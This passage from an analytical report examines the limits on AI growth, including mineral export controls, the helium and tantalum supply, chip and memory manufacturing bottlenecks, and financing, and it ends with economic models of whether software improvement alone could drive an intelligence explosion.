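At the start of December 2026, most of China's toughest mineral controls were suspended. In 2024 China had barred exports of dual-use (civilian and military) gallium, germanium and antimony products to the United States "in principle". It suspended that ban in November 2025 and has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force.

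China has two sets of export controls on rare earths. The first has required exporters to get a licence for each shipment of seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium, since April 2025, and it still applies. The second, announced in October 2025, covers five more elements, including erbium, and foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. China suspended the second set after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

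These short extensions leave American buyers unsure what they can import in February. A renewed ban would probably delay American projects more than it slowed AI worldwide, because factories in other countries could still buy the materials. The April rules could affect the power supply more than chip production, because the wait for a gas turbine is already about five years and manufacturers can't easily do without the yttrium coating.

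### Helium and the war in the Gulf

Chip factories use helium to carry heat away from wafers during processing. A physicist told Marketplace that other gases do this less well and that neon might cost 10,000 times as much (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Helium is mostly a by-product of natural gas, so producers can't make much more unless they process more gas or add recovery equipment.

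Qatar normally produces about 30 per cent of the world's helium. In 2026 Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during its war with Israel and the United States, and Iranian strikes damaged Qatar's infrastructure. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that Russia, another large producer, restricted its exports in April. China imposed a temporary export ban on 10 July, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East* (Hsiao, 2026).

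Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was badly exposed because in 2025 it got nearly 88 per cent of its rare gas imports from Qatar, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

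Chipmakers have coped so far. In November a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant closing. The memory manufacturer SK Hynix said early in the war that it had enough stock and a range of suppliers. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American company, said one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries. The industry can therefore keep working for months without nearly a third of the world's supply, at least while it can outbid other users. The shortage has not tested how chipmakers would cope if American supplies failed too. The United States had an underground reserve for such an emergency but finished selling it in 2024.

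### How shortages ease

Higher prices work fastest because they move existing supply to the buyers who value it most. KEMET, which makes tantalum capacitors, raised its prices three times in under a year. The earlier rises were typically 20 to 30 per cent on selected lines. passive-components.eu's *AI Servers Demand is Driving Tantalum Capacitor Price Hikes* describes the market as tight but orderly, and says customers who order early can get supplies. This is a trade website's view, but it is consistent with the slight fall in the price of tantalum after March.

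High prices also encourage substitution. Friedline lists aluminium, ceramics and niobium as alternatives to tantalum in capacitors, though they perform somewhat worse or cost more. Niobium is far more plentiful than tantalum. Mines produce about 112,000 tonnes of it a year, 93 per cent in Brazil, according to USGS's *Niobium* (2026). But in March 2026 the trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported that ceramic capacitors were an inadequate replacement in AI servers.

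Recycling may provide as much as 30 per cent of the tantalum that American processors use, mostly from factory scrap. Old servers would add little during rapid growth. If AI capacity doubles every year and a server lasts five years, companies retire only about one server for every 32 they install, so recovering all the tantalum from old servers would meet about 3 per cent of the demand from new ones.

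Stockpiles can cover short interruptions if they are large enough. The US government planned to buy up to 29 tonnes of tantalum in its 2025 financial year, enough for 12 days of American use. It intends such stocks for defence and aerospace.

The supply of a by-product can respond to its price quickly or hardly at all. A higher gallium price can pay for recovery equipment at an existing refinery, which takes perhaps a year or two to install, but it won't lead anyone to refine more aluminium. The *Annual Report 2026* (2026) of the Tantalum-Niobium International Study Center, the tantalum industry's trade body, also reports growing interest in by-product recovery.

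New mines are the slowest remedy. A mine often takes more than ten years from discovery to first production, and a refinery takes several. According to broker research summarised in CFi.CN's *钽供给持续紧张 AI拉动需求中枢上移* (2026), more than half of the world's tantalum mining projects are still at the exploration or feasibility stage, and little new supply is expected for two to three years. Brokers who sell shares have a reason to predict high prices, but that delay is normal for mining.

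### Whether growth will run out of materials

The argument for a hard limit is that factories need raw materials, and production that keeps doubling eventually uses up any finite stock. Miners also tend to take the richest ore first, so each further tonne requires more digging and energy. AI has to compete for these materials with electric vehicles, weapons and power grids, which are growing too.

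Reserves can grow when prices rise, because they include only what is profitable to mine. Friedline puts American tantalum resources at 55,000 tonnes, most of them uneconomic at 2025 prices. By mid-2026, the price of tantalum ore was about three times its usual level over the past 15 years. If it stays that high, some of those deposits may become worth mining, though many are low-grade or difficult to process.

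A comparison with electricity is more convincing, because it works even if reserves never grow. At the upper figure in the table's middle row, a gigawatt of AI capacity needs about 2.7 tonnes of tantalum. The 400,000 tonnes of listed reserves would then be enough for about 150 terawatts, some 40 times the world's average electricity generation. Even at the implausible upper figure in the last row, they would be enough for 8 terawatts, more than twice what the world generates. Copper gives a tighter limit. At 30 tonnes per megawatt, reserves of about a billion tonnes would be enough for 33 terawatts of data centres, or several times less if the copper in power stations and lines is counted. These calculations assume that AI could use all the reserves, but they suggest that electricity would run short long before the ores did.

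Annual tantalum output could run short much sooner than the ore. If AI capacity kept doubling every year and needed 2.7 tonnes of tantalum per gigawatt, it would need all of today's annual output in 2031. By then it would also use more than half of the world's present electricity.

Helium is the most likely exception in the long run, because it has no good substitute in chipmaking and drifts into space once it escapes. Yet the air contains about 4 billion tonnes, enough for roughly 100,000 years at the present rate of use. Extracting it would be very expensive, so even for helium the limit is price.

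A shortage would matter most in an intelligence explosion that depended on building more chips. If AI capacity doubled every few months, its builders could not wait years for a mine to open, but they could first take material from other users. On the same assumption, the about 830 tonnes of tantalum that now go into capacitors each year would be enough for 300 gigawatts of new AI capacity annually, ten times the total at the end of 2025.

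## Chip factories, memory and the pace of new computing capacity

The AI chips sold each quarter together provide about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier. High-bandwidth memory and chip packaging are probably the tightest limits on faster growth worldwide in late 2026. Electricity holds back particular American sites, and money could become the main limit within a few years. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so the limit on chips, like the limit on power, mostly delays growth.

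### From wafer to finished chip

A factory prints each of a chip's dozens of layers by projecting a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive film on the wafer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths, and for the finest, factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that used in the previous generation of machines. The machine makes this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

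Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. It sold 44 in 2024 for about €8.3 billion, or nearly €190 million each. TSMC in Taiwan, its most important customer, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

A single piece of printed silicon, called a die, can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres. Epoch AI explains that designers get round this limit by putting several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each stack is made of ordinary memory dies, nearly all of which come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The processors and the stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon whose dense copper wiring gives them thousands of short connections.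 TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS.

A wafer spends about three months in the factory, and the finished product goes on sale roughly ten weeks later. For Huawei's chips, Epoch AI assumes a further four months between sale and use. If other companies take as long, a chip enters use about nine months after the factory starts its wafer, even when the production lines already exist.

### What a new factory takes

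The cost of a chip factory rose from $7 billion in 2017 to $20 billion in 2023, mainly because the machinery became more sophisticated, according to BCG Henderson Institute's *Computing Power Lessons* (2024). TSMC can build one in Taiwan in about two years. Its first plant in Arizona took more than three, from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024.

These costs are small compared with what AI chips sell for. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. About 60 full-size dies fit on a wafer, and if 48 of them work, one wafer supplies 24 two-die chips. The processor dies for all of Nvidia's chips would then take about 250,000 wafers, roughly what one large factory produces in a year. The chips would sell for about $236 billion at $40,000 each, which is roughly the price Epoch AI gives for a recent Nvidia chip.

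The same rough method suggests that seven EUV machines could print all these processors, if each wafer needs 20 exposures and each machine does 100 an hour for 80 per cent of the year. The machines ASML makes in one year could therefore multiply production several times over, but makers of phone chips and memory want them too.

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic wafers (the kind used for processors) in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so AI companies can get more processors by outbidding the other users of those wafers. But the same four companies used over 90 per cent of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, leaving few other buyers to outbid, so more supply has to come from new production lines.

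| Input | Main makers | Share used by four AI chip designers, 2025 | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC | about 12% | 2–4 years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | over 90% | 8 months to get equipment |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% | shortage until at least the end of 2027 |

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports an eight-month wait for packaging equipment. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) says TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. If that takes two years, capacity will grow by 41 per cent a year. For total computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, each packaged wafer would have to carry about 1.8 times as much computing every year, or other companies would have to do more of the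 packaging.

### The growth of computing capacity

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

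Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The measure leaves out memory, which can matter more than speed for some work.

Most of the recent growth in computing capacity comes from better chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's sales rise from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026, an increase of only 31 per cent. But the 2026 chips average 3.9 H100-equivalents each, compared with about 2.5 for the best chip Nvidia sold in 2025, so the total computing power of the chips sold at least doubles. Of the feedback loops described earlier, chip technology has therefore contributed more than chip production. The two overlap somewhat, because newer chips also tend to have larger packages with more silicon and memory.

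The computing capacity of the largest single site has grown even faster, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 in Memphis as the largest in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026 Meta's Prometheus had 760,000. The largest is now Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million, although Amazon's site in Indiana draws more power. If the trend continued, the largest site would have more than 5 million by January 2028, but the largest planned site, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million by then. Since the largest site's capacity is growing faster than the world's, its share of the total is rising, which can't continue indefinitely.

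### The memory shortage

The IEA reported in 2026 that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed within six months, and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory makers can switch production lines from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, but Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon to store the same amount of data. Each gigabyte added by switching therefore means about three gigabytes less ordinary memory.

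AI needs so much fast memory because language models must read their parameters and a record of the conversation for each new token they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running a model with a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes. Reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds at full speed. One reading serves all users, but the chips must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. That record is about 0.3 gigabytes for 8,500 tokens and about 15 times as large for 128,000, a length that a coding agent can easily reach. With around 120 agents at that length, the chips would spend as long reading the records as they do reading the parameters.

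Epoch AI used a model of this process, adjusted to match tests on real machines, to estimate the potential output of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, when they made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By this estimate, the chips could have produced 20 billion tokens a second for short requests or 500 million for very long ones. Demand from the world's programmers alone could be 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second if all who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple.

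The growth rates are more worrying for buyers than the totals. Supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand, judging by the number of tokens that Google and other providers process, was growing about tenfold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus would disappear in a year and a half. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing power, because that capacity also depends on memory and the links between chips. This is faster than the 3.4-fold estimate for supply but still slower than the growth in demand.

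The demand figures are weak evidence of a physical shortage because they count tokens without showing the size of the models that produced them. If small, cheap models produce a growing share of tokens, demand for computing grows more slowly than the token count. Prices and usage limits also adjust. Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at busy hours, and Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive while everyday users move to smaller ones. The BCG Henderson Institute's 2024 view that structural scarcity of computing power was "far from obvious" now looks too optimistic, at least for the years up to 2028.

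### Horinger and China's shortage of chips

China has more spare electricity than the United States, so it is a test of what power can do without advanced chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power of Huawei's Horinger site from its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

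They found about 113,000 chips in operation, equal to 81,000 H100s. The earlier statement that Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity is based on this figure. The uncertainty is large, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even the highest figure is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders started clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later, so slow construction does not explain the gap. The next new building will probably open in February 2028 and add about 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 megawatts, which is over 40 per cent less computing per watt than the site has now.

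Huawei's newer chips are less powerful by this measure because the company has had to rely more on Chinese factories. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. The dies for its successor, the 950, come mostly from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. American export controls restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. But the version of the 950 that Epoch AI expects at Horinger has faster memory than the 910C, so it will compare better on some tasks.

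Memory is Huawei's tightest limit. Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half the total will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. All the chips together will have less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has dropped its plans to sell AI chips worldwide.

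More memory alone will not close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese manufacturers expand. But Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei, using only Chinese-made memory, would still produce about 1 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

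The national totals show the same pattern. China has over two-fifths of America's data-centre capacity but about a seventh of its AI computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

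### Money

AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, so increasing computing power 2.5-fold each year requires spending to grow by about 68 per cent a year. At that rate, annual spending would reach $4.7 trillion in three years, around 4 per cent of the world economy, and over $13 trillion in five. Reaching $13 trillion would require either an extraordinary shift of resources or an economy that AI had already made much larger.

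In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies can cover the shortfall with savings or borrowing, but the IEA warns that the pace of construction now depends on investor sentiment.

The Information goes further and calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that total investment will reach nearly $7 trillion by 2030. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out computing power and have much less cash than Microsoft or Google. Capital may well be the main limit for companies like these but not for the industry as a whole.

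Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in AI computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors have funded this growth because they expect large returns. Disappointing revenue could stop construction before shortages of minerals or machines did, while clear signs of an intelligence explosion might attract far more money.

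### Which limit comes first

The argument that electricity will limit new computing capacity is that chips will sit unused without enough of it. In January 2026 Elon Musk predicted that companies would soon, perhaps within the year, be making "more chips than we can turn on", except in China (Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*). The same article reports that Jensen Huang has also said access to electricity could set China and the United States apart.

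Buyers are still competing for chips, though demand should have eased by now if Musk were right about the world as a whole. In July TSMC's chief executive described packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September TSMC's two most advanced processes were also in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). On 4 December EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, was short of wafers and faced limits on optical parts and circuit boards. This evidence isn't conclusive, because companies order chips long before they switch them on and may buy more than they can use.

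Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects logic and memory chips to be the main limits on AI computing by 2030. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views, gives his estimate that the United States can add 20 gigawatts of power a year. If AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, AI will need about 1.8 times as much electricity each year. Starting from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, the world's AI would need another 24 gigawatts in 2026 and 43 in 2027. If 72 per cent of that is in the United States, the country must add 17 gigawatts in 2026 and 31 in 2027. Patel's 20 gigawatts would be enough for 2026 but not for 2027, unless a shortage of chips slowed growth.

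Memory and packaging are probably the first limit worldwide in late 2026, with electricity close behind in the United States. The order can change quickly, because a data centre needs all of these inputs. Suppose that in some year there is enough memory for 8 million chips, enough power for 9 million, enough packaging for 10 million and enough money for 12 million. Companies will install 8 million. Doubling the supply of memory would raise the total only to 9 million, because power would then run out. Adding more power as well would raise it to 10 million, the limit set by packaging.

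Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI, and attention then shifted to memory. Epoch AI also found that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Designers can ease a shortage by using less of the scarce part. Huawei, for example, designed one version of its 950 chip for the stage of a model's work that needs the least memory bandwidth, so that version could use slower memory.

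AI systems that designed much better chips would still face the same sequence of limits, and would also have to wait about nine months between starting a wafer and using the chip. At the present pace, the world's computing capacity grows about 1.6-fold in six months. An intelligence explosion that took six months or less would therefore have to run mostly on chips that already existed or were in production when it began.

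## Whether better software can get round a shortage of hardware and power

AI systems could in principle cause an intelligence explosion with existing chips and electricity, if each improvement they made to AI software sped up the next one enough. Published estimates disagree on whether the speed-up would be large enough. The main doubt is whether research can keep accelerating without more computing power for experiments.

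### A growth model for software

In a software-only explosion, AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips take over the research that people now do. If they find a method that halves the computation each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, who then look for the next method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 set of models by nine economists, calls this process "self-sustaining acceleration" when it needs no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

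Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. But the first AI able to do all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people, until better software reduced the computing power each copy needed. Forethought guesses that automation would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

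What happens next depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Forethought measures this with a number r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes the same time. For other values, the work needed grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling. Dividing that by the doubled workforce gives

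time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |
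| Total for a 32-fold gain | 300 days | 73 days |

Even the process that fizzles out makes software about 30 times as efficient in its first year. With r at 3, the waits between doublings total less than three months no matter how many doublings follow, so the formula implies infinite progress by then. That can't happen, because r has to fall as software approaches whatever limits it has.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) restates the threshold as a reproduction number, like the number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. When the number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. The speed of progress doesn't show whether AI has passed the threshold, because talented researchers can make fast progress below it, and AI can pass it before anyone notices an acceleration.

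To estimate r from history, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought raised its own estimate for AI to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out new abilities and methods that improve a model after its main training. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had more computing power every year while they made those gains. Both adjustments are guesses, and the final range includes 1, so the model alone isn't enough to tell whether an explosion would happen.

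### How fast software is improving

| What improves | Gain per year | What the measure mixes in or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to train a language model to a given standard | 2.8-fold | Leaves out most improvements made after the main training |
| Energy per AI task | at least 10-fold | Includes better chips |
| Price of running a model at a given standard | 9- to 900-fold | Includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins |
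| Capacity for agent work | 4.6-fold | Includes more chips and faster memory |

Only the first row measures software alone. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a possible range of 5 to 14 months. Fine-tuning (short extra training for a particular purpose), giving a model tools, and similar methods sometimes improve results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, so the true gain from software is probably higher.

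The IEA finds that energy per task falls at least tenfold a year through software and hardware improvements together. Chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, which leaves a factor of about seven from other sources. Some of that comes from running servers closer to capacity and using smaller models. Developers can often make a small model match an older large one by training it on the large one's answers, but someone has to build the large model first, and the figure excludes the energy that takes. The figure therefore measures how quickly the energy needed for an existing ability falls. Efficiency may improve more slowly for new abilities.

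Prices have the same weakness, and how fast they fall depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen.

The amount of agent work that chips can serve grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Much of that gain comes from memory and the links between chips, which are hardware. The 4.6-fold figure also leaves out any improvement in the agents themselves, because it measures the quantity of work and not its quality.

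Software doesn't improve automatically. Forethought cites a survey of how algorithms of all kinds improved over several decades when used on very large problems. Almost half of the algorithm families barely improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

### Why experiments might hold research back

AI research is largely experimental. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it, and that takes computing power. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips could think of many experiments but might have to wait to run them.

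Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs gives. Tom Davidson uses one in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

speed of progress = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Compute and labour, which includes the work of AI researchers, are both set to 1 for today. ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is negative, both inputs are necessary, as in a bakery with one oven, where a second baker helps but a hundredth doesn't. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and the speed approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

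| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Estimates from the rest of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI took a value of −0.4 from American manufacturing and argued that, if AI research is similar, a software-only explosion would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. On that assumption, progress could never become more than six times as fast as now, and it would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

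Past progress may also have depended on growing hardware in a way the formula doesn't capture. Each increase in computing power let researchers try methods that only work at a larger scale, and some of the easy discoveries may have come from being the first to work at that scale. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have no new scale to explore.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson argues that research needs experiments, and that computing power matters only because experiments use it. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of chips doesn't fix either the number of experiments or the effective computing power.

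A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and better software doesn't provide more of those. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over ten years, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow down. Small experiments can also help predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. This is good evidence against the strict version of the sceptic's claim, but weaker evidence about fixed hardware, since total computing power grew enormously in the same ten years.

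He also doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. Economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of workers to machines has varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would multiply it by thousands or more. Their estimates also cover only additional workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, above the ceiling of 5.7 for a ρ of −0.4. Eight guesses don't prove much, but they show how low a limit the manufacturing figure sets.

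Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. If so, fixed hardware would make little difference at first but a great deal once labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. These numbers are tentative, and he says more research could change his mind.

The length of training runs could also slow an intelligence explosion. Forethought expects it to delay an explosion but not prevent one. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could use a factor of 3 to shorten training and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model.

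### Estimates from AI research itself

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour and compute replace each other in AI research, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline version, the two substitute well, so fixed hardware would not put a ceiling on progress. In a second version, which accounts for the growing size of the leading models, neither can make up for a shortage of the other. Which version is right depends on whether small experiments are good enough, and Davidson and the sceptics disagree about that too.

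An intelligence explosion could fizzle even without a ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* sets ρ at 0, which means no ceiling, but attributes about two thirds of research output to compute. Holding compute fixed therefore cuts r to roughly a third of its value, below 1. The same cut would lower Forethought's first range for r from 1–4 to 0.3–1.3. However, if using less compute per experiment counts as having more compute, the compute input grows along with the labour and most of the cut disappears. The article recommends testing this, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

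The best recent evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

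In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting that increase in compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute as well makes it twice as fast. The model assumes that compute matters a lot, although Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

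METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next year, though according to Globaia its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the judgement. Anthropic's spending on compute has also been growing about fourfold a year, so its experience shows that AI can speed up research while hardware grows, but not whether AI could do so with fixed hardware. In a July 2026 note for METR, two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* said that shortages of data, compute or experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out, but that there was no overwhelming evidence for any of these.

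A company could also get more chips by outbidding other users, even if the world's total stayed fixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They could have increased their combined share three- to fivefold using chips that already existed.

### How much room software has

Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching a limit. They start from the computation in a human lifetime of learning, which they put at about 10^24 FLOP because a brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second would perform that many in 30 years.

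They compare this with a hypothetical model they call GPT-6, which takes 10^29 FLOP to train. They got that figure by assuming that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If each of its operations is as useful as one of the brain's, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching the brain's efficiency would gain 5 orders of magnitude.

AI could learn more efficiently than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they take in teaches them little, and evolution was limited to cells that fit inside a skull. Davidson and colleagues allow another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for better data and better algorithms, which brings the total to between 9 and 17, with a midpoint of 13. The midpoint would be 12 if the model took 10^28 FLOP to train.

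The range of 4 to 12 is the weakest step. It contributes more than half of the total, and it rests on judgements about how much better than a brain a learning system could be, rather than on physical law. Carlsmith's main range for the brain would move the lifetime figure by two orders of magnitude in either direction. That figure also leaves out evolution, and a machine that had to find the brain's inherited structure for itself would need more than 10^24 FLOP.

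The figure of 10^29 was a guess about the future. The largest training run with a known size is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and starting from there would reduce the midpoint to about 11. The estimate also covers only training, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs a finished model. Better training efficiency raises that number only indirectly, for instance when a developer uses it to make a small model as able as a large one.

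Even a much lower ceiling of 5 orders of magnitude would leave room for a great deal of change, since that is about the increase in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. At the present rate of a doubling about every six months, software would take 8 years to gain 5 orders of magnitude and 22 years to gain 13.

### Why more efficient AI uses more energy

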